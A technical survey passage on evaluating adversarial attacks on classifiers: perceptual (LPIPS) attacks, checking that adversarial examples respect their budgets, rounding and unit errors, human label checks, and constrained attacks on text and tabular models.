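Projecting onto an LPIPS limit is hard because the limit applies to activations while the attack changes pixels. In activation space, the permitted set is a ball, and shrinking the difference would bring any point back into it. But usually no image produces the shrunken activations. The permitted set in pixel space is non-convex, so there may be several nearest points and no formula for any of them. Other distances can avoid this problem. *Frame the adversary* (2026) limits a change δ by $\delta^{T} M \delta \le \varepsilon^2$ for a fixed matrix M, and proves that the nearest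 permitted point is unique. Finding it requires searching for a single number.

### The three attacks

PPGD (perceptual projected gradient descent) copies PGD as closely as the distance allows. PGD's usual step would be a poor choice here, because some pixel changes affect the activations far more than others. PPGD therefore approximates both the loss and the activations by straight lines around the current image. It then looks for the step that raises the loss most for a fixed LPIPS length. If J is the matrix of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel, that step points along

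$$(J^{T}J)^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

If two pixels raise the loss equally fast but affect different activations, the first ten times as strongly as the second, the step changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first. Inverting this matrix for a whole image would take too much computation, so PPGD approximates the result with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only repeated multiplications.

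After each step, PPGD projects the image back if it has left the bound, and this projection is also approximate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two methods. Bisection draws a straight line from the original image to the current one and halves the interval ten times to find where the line crosses the bound. The published pseudocode returns the last point tried, which can lie outside the bound by up to about a thousandth of the line's length. Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance inwards, aiming slightly inside the bound, and repeats until the image is within it, usually after two or three steps.

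The choice between them can change the result a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked an ImageNet-100 network that they had trained on perceptual attacks, a procedure they call PAT. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class. With distances computed using AlexNet, PPGD left an accuracy of 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. With distances computed using the attacked network itself, at a budget of 0.25, bisection gave the stronger attack, leaving an accuracy of 43.3% compared with 49.7% for Newton's method, so neither projection is a safe default.

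LPA (Lagrangian perceptual attack) uses a linear penalty in place of repeated projection. It maximises

$$L(x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

where L is the margin loss. Every step has a set length in LPIPS distance. To get it, LPA makes a small trial move in the gradient's direction, sees how quickly the distance grows, and scales the step accordingly. The step length shrinks from ε to ε/10 over a run. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and, if a run ends outside the bound, multiplies λ by ten for the next one. There are five runs, each continuing from the image where the previous one ended, so λ can go as high as 100. LPA projects the final image if it is still outside.

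Fast-LPA takes the same kind of steps in a single run, raising λ from 1 to 10, with no final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues made it for PAT, which has to attack every training image repeatedly. They warned that it "cannot be used for evaluation, but it is fine for training", because its outputs may lie outside the bound.

A one-dimensional example shows how far outside its bound Fast-LPA can end. Suppose the loss rises by 6 for every unit of LPIPS distance, ε is 0.5, and the attack takes ten steps, as in the authors' training commands. The steps shrink from 0.40 to 0.05. For the first seven, λ is below 6, so they move the point outwards to 1.55. The last three pull it back by only 0.19, and the attack returns a point at 1.35, almost three times the limit. If the loss rises by only 2 per unit, the same schedule ends at 0.49, just inside the limit. Whether Fast-LPA stays within its bound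 therefore depends on how steeply the loss rises for each image.

This saves considerable computation. The table shows the computation needed for 40-step runs, calculated with Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas, using AlexNet to measure distance and bisection for the projection.

| Attack | Penalty weight λ | Projection | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | None | After every step | 800 | 800 |
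| LPA | 0.01 to 100 over five runs | At the end | 612 | 412 |
| Fast-LPA | 1 to 10 within one run | None | 121 | 81 |

### The PWCF solver

PWCF stands for "PyGRANSO with constraint folding". PyGRANSO is a general solver for problems with hard constraints, and it can handle functions with kinks, as most neural networks have. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) released it with a demonstration that sets up the perceptual attack at a bound of 0.5 in eight lines of code, not counting the model and the distance. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, a workshop paper by Liang, Liang and colleagues from the same year, added the folding. The 2023 paper added minimum-norm attacks.

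PyGRANSO also balances the loss against the violation, but it adjusts the balance during the search:

1. It approximates the loss and the constraints around the current image and computes a direction that should improve both.
2. If that direction would reduce the violation too little, it computes a second direction that ignores the loss. It then lowers the weight on the loss until the first direction does nearly as well on the violation as the second.
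3. It searches along the chosen direction for a suitable step length.

So nobody has to guess λ in advance. The balance can still go wrong when the loss grows very large, so PWCF caps the loss, at about 4.6 for cross-entropy with 100 classes.

Constraint folding combines many constraints into one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with an upper and a lower limit, and solvers of this type slow down badly with thousands of separate constraints. PWCF measures how far each value falls outside its limits and takes the Euclidean norm of those distances. For example, the values 1.03, 0.50 and −0.04 fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1 by 0.03, 0 and 0.04, so the folded number is 0.05. It is zero only if every value is valid. Folding creates a kink at zero, which would cause problems for many solvers, but PyGRANSO can handle it.

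PWCF also has a better stopping rule than most attacks, which run for a set number of steps. It stops when the total constraint violation and a measure called stationarity both fall below a tolerance, 0.01 in most of these experiments. Stationarity combines recent gradients of the loss and the constraints, and a value near zero means that small moves are no longer expected to improve the result. If PWCF reaches its iteration limit first, the evaluator can use both values to decide whether to let it continue. To avoid a bad start, PWCF runs briefly from ten random starting points and then restarts from the most promising one.

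### The ImageNet-100 test

Liang and colleagues ran all four methods at ε = 0.5 against a PAT network published by Laidlaw and colleagues, using the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. The table gives the violation rate (the share of final outputs outside the constraint) and the valid success rate.

| Attack | Cross-entropy: violation rate | Cross-entropy: valid success rate | Margin loss: violation rate | Margin loss: valid success rate |
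|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| PPGD | 5.44% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PWCF | 0.62% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

With the margin loss, Fast-LPA broke the bound on about 2,080 images. Liang and colleagues do not say how many of those outputs fooled the network. If all of them did, an evaluator who never measured the distances could have reported a success rate of up to 98.4%, the sum of 41.6% and 56.8%. With cross-entropy, the unchecked rate could have been as high as 77.3%, compared with a valid rate of 3.54%.

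The cross-entropy results look even worse when compared with no attack. Liang and colleagues calculate success rates over all images, including the roughly 25% that this network misclassifies unaltered. Returning every image unchanged would therefore give a valid success rate of about 25% with no violations. With cross-entropy, PPGD barely exceeded that rate, and Fast-LPA fell far below it because it moved already misclassified images outside the bound.

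All four methods did better with the margin loss. Liang and colleagues attribute PWCF's trouble with cross-entropy to the gradient of that loss, which grows as the loss rises while the constraint stays on the same scale. The same explanation probably holds for Fast-LPA's penalty, since λ stops at 10 however steep the loss becomes. The margin-loss columns are also the fairer comparison, because Laidlaw and colleagues designed their attacks around a margin loss.

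PWCF found an adversarial example within the bound for 100% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy at this budget is 0%, and any shortfall from 100% in the margin-loss column is a failure of the attack. PPGD stayed within the bound on every image but failed to find an adversarial example for 61.5% of them. An evaluation using only PPGD would therefore have reported a robust accuracy of 61.5%, and checking every distance would not have revealed the error.

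Fast-LPA's unchecked rate, which might have been 98.4%, would have been closer to the truth than its valid rate of 56.8%. This would have been luck, because the budget happened to be so generous that a permitted example existed for every image where Fast-LPA returned a forbidden one. A tighter budget would not guarantee that. Discarding the violations was still right, but it made 43.2% of the images look robust when a better attack would have succeeded on them.

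LPA comes from the same family and reached 97.0% without violations. It differs from Fast-LPA in its search for λ and its final projection, and it is unclear from the table which mattered more. Projecting Fast-LPA's outputs and retesting them would have helped to separate the two effects with little extra work.

Liang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, also built the winning method, and the success rate they report for a competitor, PPGD, looks low. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own evaluation of an AlexNet-based PAT network on ImageNet-100, PPGD left an accuracy of 31.1%, while Liang and colleagues' result implies 61.5%. The number of steps, the projection method or small differences between the networks could account for the gap. The two papers nearly agree on LPA, with accuracies of 1.6% and 3.0%. PPGD is weaker than LPA in both papers, so that conclusion seems safe, but I would not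 rely on either paper for how much weaker it is.

On fixed-budget problems with the ordinary ℓp distances, PWCF took about ten times as long as APGD. Liang and colleagues recommend it for evaluation, where reliability matters most, but think it may be too slow for training. An evaluator with little computing time could run LPA first, then use PWCF only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Here that would have been about 150 of the 5,000 images.

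### What a budget of 0.5 tests

Liang and colleagues also used PWCF as a minimum-norm attack on 85 ImageNet-100 images, with the same network and distance. Every robustness radius they found was well below 0.5, and the true radii are no larger. They conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget.

A budget of 0.5 is too large for comparing defences on these images. A perfect attack would succeed on every image, so two networks with very different robustness radii would both have 0% accuracy, and any difference in their reported accuracies would come from the attack. The budget is still useful for comparing attacks, because the correct success rate is known to be 100%.

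But Laidlaw and colleagues chose their budgets based on what people can see. The table gives the share of image pairs that participants in their study called different. For pairs of identical images, the share was 4.1%.

| Attack | Budget | Pairs called different |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% |
| LPA | 0.25 | 14% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% |
| LPA | 1 | 45% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 4/255 | 11% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 8/255 | 39% |

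By this measure, an LPIPS budget of 0.5 is no laxer than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If most people don't notice a change and the network fails anyway, a robust accuracy of 0% describes the network fairly. But the budget is too large for comparing defences, because a score of 0% helps little in ranking them.

Reporting results at several budgets would serve both. When Laidlaw and colleagues halved the budget to 0.25, LPA's success rate against a PAT network fell from 98.4% to 76.5%, although a stronger attack might close part of that gap. Radii give the success rate at every budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced ALMA, a minimum-norm attack that handles LPIPS, although Liang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that searched for radii in this distance. At every step, ALMA raises the weight on misclassification if the model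 is still right and lowers it if the model is wrong, averaging each new weight with earlier ones to avoid sudden jumps. It returns the smallest change it found that fooled the model.

### Later evaluations and later attacks

It would be easy to evaluate with Fast-LPA by mistake, because the import example on the authors' code page, *perceptual advex*, loads that attack. The evaluation commands further down the page use PPGD and LPA. Several later papers nevertheless used Fast-LPA only for training. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) trains with Fast-LPA and evaluates with the two slower attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) also evaluates with PPGD and LPA, at the same budget of 0.5. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) trains with the fast approximation and allows 40 iterations for its LPIPS evaluation.

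Newer attacks with limits that are hard to enforce still differ in whether they enforce them on the final output. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) changes a neural representation of a signal while limiting the change in the signal itself, so it has no simple projection either. It takes small corrective steps during the search and then clamps the result to the permitted set before classifying it. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, clips every image to its ℓ∞ budget but treats its perceptual limit, a minimum SSIM, as a penalty. SSIM is an older similarity score on which 1 means identical. An image can therefore pass the ℓ∞ check and fail the SSIM one, so the evaluator has to measure both. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates under strict perceptual limits, which comes close to a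 valid success rate for this kind of threat model.

Even an output that meets an LPIPS limit exactly may look wrong to a person, because a neural network computes the distance and an attack can exploit the network's errors. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes attacking perceptual distances with the same PGD-like methods used against classifiers. appliedAI's *perceptual metrics* calls such distances unsuitable for comparing attacks, since adversarial images can fool them. That seems too sweeping given the 0.94 correlation Laidlaw and colleagues found, though they studied only seven kinds of attack.

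Changing the network behind the distance can also change how robust a defence appears. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version hardened against attack and rebuilt PPGD and LPA around it. A PAT network that had shown some robustness under the original distance was highly vulnerable under the new one. LPIPS is also no longer the closest match to human judgement. *JLD* (2026) reports a distance, derived without human labels, that outperforms every learned deep distance it was compared with.

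Some recent papers use LPIPS only to describe finished images, and draw narrower conclusions from it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* found that capping the change to each pixel value cut the median LPIPS distance of one ImageNet attack by about 68%, but explicitly did not infer that people would miss the changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) asked eight participants to judge whether individual images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of those from DiffAttack, the hardest to detect of the four attacks tested, and 19.0% of those from the paper's own method.

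## Checking that each adversarial example is allowed

An evaluator can only find violations like Fast-LPA's by measuring the finished images, and the program that measures them should share no code with the attack. If the attack converts ε to the wrong units, a distance check inside the same program will probably repeat the mistake and pass every image. *mnist challenge*, a public contest to fool a network that classifies handwritten digits, kept the check separate from the attack. Attackers emailed the organisers a file of 10,000 altered images, and the organisers ran their own script to check that the images obeyed the rules and to measure a secret model's accuracy on them.

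### The procedure

A single team can do the same with two programs. The version below assumes an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an attacker who must deliver ordinary 8-bit image files.

```
# Program 1: the attack
save(x, y, x_adv)        # originals, correct classes, final outputs (unrounded)

# Program 2: the check, which imports nothing from the attack
x, y, x_adv = load()
for each image i:
    in_range  = all values of x_adv[i] are >= 0 and <= 1
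    a         = round(255 * x[i])        # as signed integers
    b         = round(255 * x_adv[i])
    in_budget = max(|b - a|) <= 8
    feasible  = in_range and in_budget
    raw[i]    = model(x_adv[i]) != y[i]
    valid[i]  = feasible and model(b / 255) != y[i]

report: raw success rate, valid success rate, violation rate,
        and the largest |b - a| over all images
```

The range test comes before the rounding because conversion to 8 bits can hide an out-of-range value. For example, 1.02 becomes 260, which some software cuts to 255 and other software wraps round to 4. The subtraction needs signed integers because 3 minus 5 is 254 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic. Each test should pass an image only if a required condition is true, such as a distance of at most 8. If a numerical error has left a "not a number" value in an image, every comparison with that value is false, so a test that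 rejects distances greater than 8 would let the image through.

Running the model again on the saved images is useful even when the attack has logged its successes, because the log and the saved image can describe different points. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returns the last point of the search even if only an earlier one fooled the model. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. A second run makes the success count match the saved images, but it can't recover a success that the attack found but didn't return.

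In a count over all test images, those that the model gets wrong before any attack remain errors whatever the attack returned.

If the threat model allows pixels to take any real value between 0 and 1, the evaluator can skip the rounding and compare the distances directly. The test then needs a small tolerance, because adding 8/255 to a pixel and subtracting the original can give slightly more than 8/255 in single-precision arithmetic. A tolerance of one millionth, only about 1/4000 of a grey level, is ample.

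### Rounding to whole grey levels

A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 grey levels. A pixel that starts at level 100 may rise to 107.65, which rounds to 108, and a change of 8 levels is over the limit. Truncating the decimals does not solve this, because a pixel lowered to 92.35 becomes 92, which is also 8 levels away. With a budget of 8/255, rounding keeps the pixel within the limit because the original and both limits are whole levels. Truncation can still push it over the limit. If the computer stores level 92 as 91.99999, truncation gives 91, which is 9 levels from 100.

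The simplest remedy is to choose budgets in whole levels. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) always gives ε on the scale from 0 to 255, which makes a fractional budget easy to spot. The evaluator should also save examples as PNG files or raw arrays, because JPEG compression alters pixel values.

Rounding can also destroy the adversarial effect. Carlini and Wagner expected it to make their examples slightly worse. They rounded every finished image, repaired damaged ones by changing one pixel value at a time, and reported success rates only for the rounded images. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 published tools with their default settings and found that some successful attacks from 14 of them failed after rounding. The table shows five of the tools, each run on the same 100 ImageNet images.

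| Attack | How it searches | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | PGD without a random start, in whole-level steps | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | Weighted penalty, as in Szegedy and colleagues' attack | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | PGD with gradients estimated from the model's answers | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | Repeated straight-line estimates of the nearest class boundary | 100% | 23% |
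| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | Smallest change, with a searched weight | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, and some attacks were targeted while others were not, so the table can't be used to rank them. The last row shows what can happen when someone downloads the tool and leaves out the repair step. It does not overturn Carlini and Wagner's published figures, which already included rounding. When Bu and colleagues ran the version with the repair on MNIST, far more examples survived and the changes were no larger.

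Attacks that look for the smallest change are especially fragile because they stop just past the class boundary, where a tiny shift can restore the right answer. Bu and colleagues found that rounding undid none of the original BIM attack's successes. The Foolbox version adds a search for the point nearest the boundary, and with that search switched on, rounding undid 90% of BIM's successes.

Image size also matters. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) measured how often several ℓ2 attacks succeeded within a fixed distance, with and without rounding. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, rounding changed the success rates of the four attacks below by at most one percentage point. The table gives the ImageNet results, with a distance limit of 1 and 100 gradient computations per attack. BP (boundary projection) is Zhang and colleagues' own attack, which moves along the class boundary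 after reaching it.

| Attack | Success within ℓ2 distance 1, unrounded | Success within ℓ2 distance 1, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 99% | 97% |
| BP | 100% | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack had a low success rate before rounding because a hundred computations are very few for it, but this does not explain why the rate fell to zero after rounding. In a large image, the attack can spread its change over so many values that each one changes very little. On ImageNet, BP's unrounded changes had an average length of 0.16 over 268,203 values per image, or about 0.08 grey levels per value, so rounding to the nearest level would erase most of such a change. On MNIST, the average length was 1.35 over 784 values, or about 12 levels per value, so rounding hardly matters.

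Longer changes have the opposite problem, because rounding errors add to their length. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, rounding increases the length of a random change to an ImageNet picture from 1 to about 1.14. A change that was at the ℓ2 limit before rounding can therefore exceed it afterwards.

DDN and BP avoid most of this by rounding during the search, which lets later steps correct the damage. When Zhang and colleagues rounded BP's images only at the end, all the images still fooled the model, but their average distance from the originals was 1.43. Rounding at every iteration reduced it to 0.32, and adjusting each step in advance for the effect of rounding reduced it to 0.28. An evaluator whose threat model requires image files should therefore round during the attack and keep the final check as a safeguard.

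### Wrong units, wrong order and loose tolerances

Most image classifiers take pixel values between 0 and 1, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, which is usually 0.229 for the red values of ImageNet pictures. If someone applies ε = 8/255 after this step, the real limit on a red value is 0.229 times as large, or about 1.8 grey levels instead of 8. The attack then searches a much smaller set than the threat model allows, and the model looks more robust than it is. Every output still passes the distance test, because 1.8 is less than 8, so the procedure reports the largest change over all images. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8 levels normally uses all 8 somewhere, so a maximum of 2 means something is wrong.

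The size of the error depends on the model. Bu and colleagues list three conversions commonly used for ImageNet networks, which map a pixel at level i to i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, or i minus the mean level of the training images. A limit of 8/255 on the converted values allows a change of 8 grey levels under the first, 4 under the second and 0.03 under the third. Copying ε from one codebase to another can therefore weaken an attack by shrinking its perturbation limit by a factor of more than 200.

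The box constraint can be applied wrongly for the same reason. With a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, normalization converts a red value of 0 to −2.1 and a red value of 1 to 2.2. Clipping the converted values to between 0 and 1 raises everything darker than the mean to the mean, which ruins the image and makes the attack appear to succeed. It is safest to make normalization the first layer of the model, so that the attack and the check both work on values from 0 to 1.

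The order of clipping and projection can also cause an image to break one of the limits. If projection only shrinks a change, either order gives an image within both limits, as in the earlier two-pixel example. The order matters when an operation can lengthen a change, as DDN's rescaling to exactly ε can. For example, with pixels of 0.9 and 0.5, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and a clipped change of 0.1 in each pixel, the change has length 0.14. Rescaling it to 0.3 raises each part to 0.21 and pushes the first pixel to 1.11, which is out of range. DDN avoids this by clipping after it rescales. Display and saving routines sometimes rescale an image so that its brightest pixel becomes 1. If that pixel was at 0.9, another at 0.45 moves to 0.5, a change of nearly 13 grey levels that the attack did not make.

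Solvers for constrained problems add a further risk because they accept small violations by design. PWCF's usual tolerance of 0.01 applies to the folded violation of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, for which Liang and colleagues set an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. A folded violation of 0.01 could mean that every value exceeds the limit by 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey level, or that one value changed by 0.04, a third more than the budget allows. Liang and colleagues consider 0.01 reasonable because the loss barely improves when the solver continues beyond it. That is a good reason to stop searching, but it doesn't make the final image feasible. An evaluator can tighten the tolerance, or clip the result to ε and run the model on it again. The same tolerance matters less for a perceptual budget of 0.5, where it is 2% of the limit.

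### What to do with violators

Once the check has found infeasible outputs, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. There are three defensible choices.

| Treatment | Extra computation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the image as a failed attack | None | Robust accuracy is too high wherever a permitted change exists that the attack did not return |
| Project the image back, then run the model again | The projection and one forward pass per image | Robust accuracy is still too high, but usually by less |
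| Attack the original again with a method that enforces the limit | A full attack per image | Robust accuracy is too high only where the second attack also misses |

All three options give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Liang and colleagues chose the first to compare perceptual attacks. It is a fair way to judge an attack, because returning forbidden images is a fault of the attack, but it makes the model look more robust than it is, as in the earlier example with 100 images.

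*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest whose organisers used projection to enforce the perturbation limit. They gave each batch of 100 images a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels and told the attack which one applied. They then projected every returned image into the permitted ℓ∞ range and ran the defences on the projected images. An attack that exceeded the budget was not disqualified, but it earned a point only if its projected image still fooled a defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and automatic projection meant the organisers did not have to trust each entrant's code to respect the limit.

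If an evaluator projects an adversarial example back within the limit without retesting whether it still fools the model, the reported robust accuracy can be lower than the true figure. When a perceptual limit has no projection formula, the evaluator can bisect along the line from the example back to the original, as long as the point they keep has passed the distance test.

For judging a model, the sensible order that takes the least computation is to project and retest first, then run a stricter attack on every image for which no allowed example has fooled the model, including those where the first attack stayed within the limit but failed. The evaluator should also publish the original violation rate, since a high rate means that the first attack did much of its searching outside the permitted set.

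Sometimes it is better to correct the budget. If every violation comes from rounding 7.65 levels up to 8, the evaluator can state the budget as 8/255, which makes those outputs feasible. The result then applies to a slightly larger ε, so every model in the comparison needs the same budget.

### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

An image can pass all these checks and still be an unfair way to test a model, because the permitted change may have removed or replaced the object in the picture. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same flat grey. RobustBench chooses its budgets on the principle that the true label should stay the same for every permitted change. Liang and colleagues object that this principle would justify other values equally well, and they found no rigorous argument for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

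Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the principle on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and kept the altered versions of the 2,629 images it got wrong. Three members of the team sorted these altered images into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, at home or in the office, and then classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, as a fourth participant, classified the altered images.

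The three people correctly identified about 64% of the altered pictures on average, and GPT-4 identified 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would identify all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly. They counted a picture as still showing its original class if at least two of the four participants named that class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too unclear to identify.

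These 727 pictures account for 7.27 percentage points of the network's 26.29% error, more than twice the 3-point improvement over the previous record. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The attack probably did not cause all of the human errors. The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without an attack, so many of them were hard to begin with. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the clean ones. Whether that is a drop in percentage points or a relative drop, people must have missed 11% to 15% of the clean versions. Hard originals could then explain 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy falls short of 100%. The participants were also few, belonged to the team and always saw the altered version first. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of participants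 and have put some of the images online as a public quiz.

They also fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of training data. Even with unlimited computing power, the curves level off near 90%, close to the human estimate. The match is consistent with about a tenth of the attacked images no longer having a correct label. However, the human estimate depends on images made to fool one particular network, and an attack aimed at people might lower it further.

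Attacks on strong defences should change an image's correct label more often than attacks on weak ones. An ordinary network can be fooled by a pattern that means nothing to a person, but a robust network may be fooled only when the visible shapes change. Bartoldson and colleagues review earlier experiments that support this. Images made to fool robust networks fooled people more easily, while images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Changed labels therefore matter most when comparing the top-ranked models, whose scores differ by only a few points.

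Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark. This would make scores easier to compare with human performance, but it could also hide real errors. An image that no longer fits its label after an attack on one network may still be clear after an attack on another. Even for the same network, a smaller change to the original might have caused an error while leaving the object recognisable. The 79.49% figure counts none of the 727 images as errors.

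An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the valid success rate and reporting a label check beside it. People from outside the team would classify a random sample of the feasible successes, mixed with unaltered pictures, and could answer "cannot tell". If 20 of 200 altered pictures had lost their original label, the estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For the pictures that people misread, the evaluator can run a minimum-norm attack on the originals and show the participants the closer examples it finds. If the object is recognisable in one of those, the model has made a real error on that image.

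## Limits that are rules instead of distances: text, prompts and tables

A pixel limit works because a small change to an image usually leaves its subject recognisable. The same is not true of text and tables, where one changed word can reverse the meaning of a review and one changed number can give a loan applicant more open accounts than total accounts. Threat models for such data therefore use rules, with or without a distance limit. An altered input is feasible only if it satisfies every rule, so the evaluator needs a way to test each one.

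### Synonym attacks on text classifiers

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules for text attacks into four kinds. For each kind, the table shows a change to the sentence "The hotel was clean and quiet" that breaks the rule.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | The hotel was clean and empty. |
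| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | The hotel were clean and quiet. |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Th3 h0tel wass cleean annd qu1et. |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered to a reader | The hostelry was clean and quiet. |

Which rules apply depends on the attacker. A copied essay meant to pass a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who share pirated documents may not care that a file looks altered.

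Morris and colleagues then examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler ranks the words by importance and replaces them one at a time, and GeneticAttack evolves a population of candidate texts. Their developers claimed that both preserve meaning and grammar and do not look suspicious. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and set an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, which readers may judge by how few words differ. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges who saw a mix of real and TextFooler-altered sentences labelled 69.2% of them correctly, where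 guessing would give 50%.

They also built a stricter TextFooler. The attack represents words as vectors and swaps one word for another only if their vectors have a high enough cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The stricter version raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between vectors for the whole original and altered texts, and runs a grammar checker on every candidate. Morris and colleagues based both thresholds on human ratings. The table gives success rates against BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for each task.

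| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version | Stricter version without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Removing only the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset, probably because the similarity thresholds had already excluded most of the ungrammatical swaps.

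The stricter attack applied its limits at every step of the search, so the drop doesn't come only from discarding bad outputs at the end. But similarity scores only approximate meaning. A threshold high enough to satisfy readers on average will still reject some acceptable rewordings and let some bad ones through. On Yelp, the stricter outputs still averaged 3.94, just under the pass mark. The low success rates therefore measure what synonym swaps achieve under these thresholds. BERT might do much worse against good paraphrases, a question that Morris and colleagues left open.

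Loose limits had also produced a false ranking of attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted word similarities as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of the film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. GeneticAttack's search needed over 40 times as many queries to the model to gain this small advantage.

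These figures come from 2020 classifiers and attacks, but other researchers found the same weakness. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) concluded that most text attacks fool their target, but often with unnatural language that no longer fits the original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about newer word-based attacks and judged the attacks impractical wherever a person reads the text.

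### Rules for the columns of a table

Rules for tables are easier to test than rules for language because a program can evaluate them exactly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a 2024 conference paper by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, uses four kinds of rules. Some columns are immutable, meaning that the attacker can't change them. Each column has a lower and an upper bound, and a type such as whole number or category. The fourth kind relates columns to each other or to their original values.

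One of their datasets, LCLD, comes from the American lender Lending Club. A model predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the attack tries to turn a rejected application into an accepted one. The researchers specify that the attack cannot change 19 columns that the lender controls, and they take the bounds from the most extreme values in the training data.

A gradient attack needs each relation expressed as a quantity that it can reduce step by step. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, translates every rule into a penalty that is zero exactly when the rule holds and otherwise measures how far the row is from satisfying it.

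| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | $\max(0,\; a-b)$ |
| a equals b | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| a is one of several permitted values | Distance from a to the nearest permitted value |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of the two penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | Smaller of the two penalties |

Take an application with three rules. The loan must run for 36 or 60 months, the applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total, and a fourth column must equal the open accounts divided by the total. The penalty for the whole row is

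$$\min(|\text{term}-36|,\,|\text{term}-60|) + \max(0,\,\text{open}-\text{total}) + \left|\text{ratio}-\frac{\text{open}}{\text{total}}\right|$$

| Column | Original | After a gradient step | After repairing the ratio | Later in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term in months | 36 | 41 | 41 | 36 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Accounts in total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
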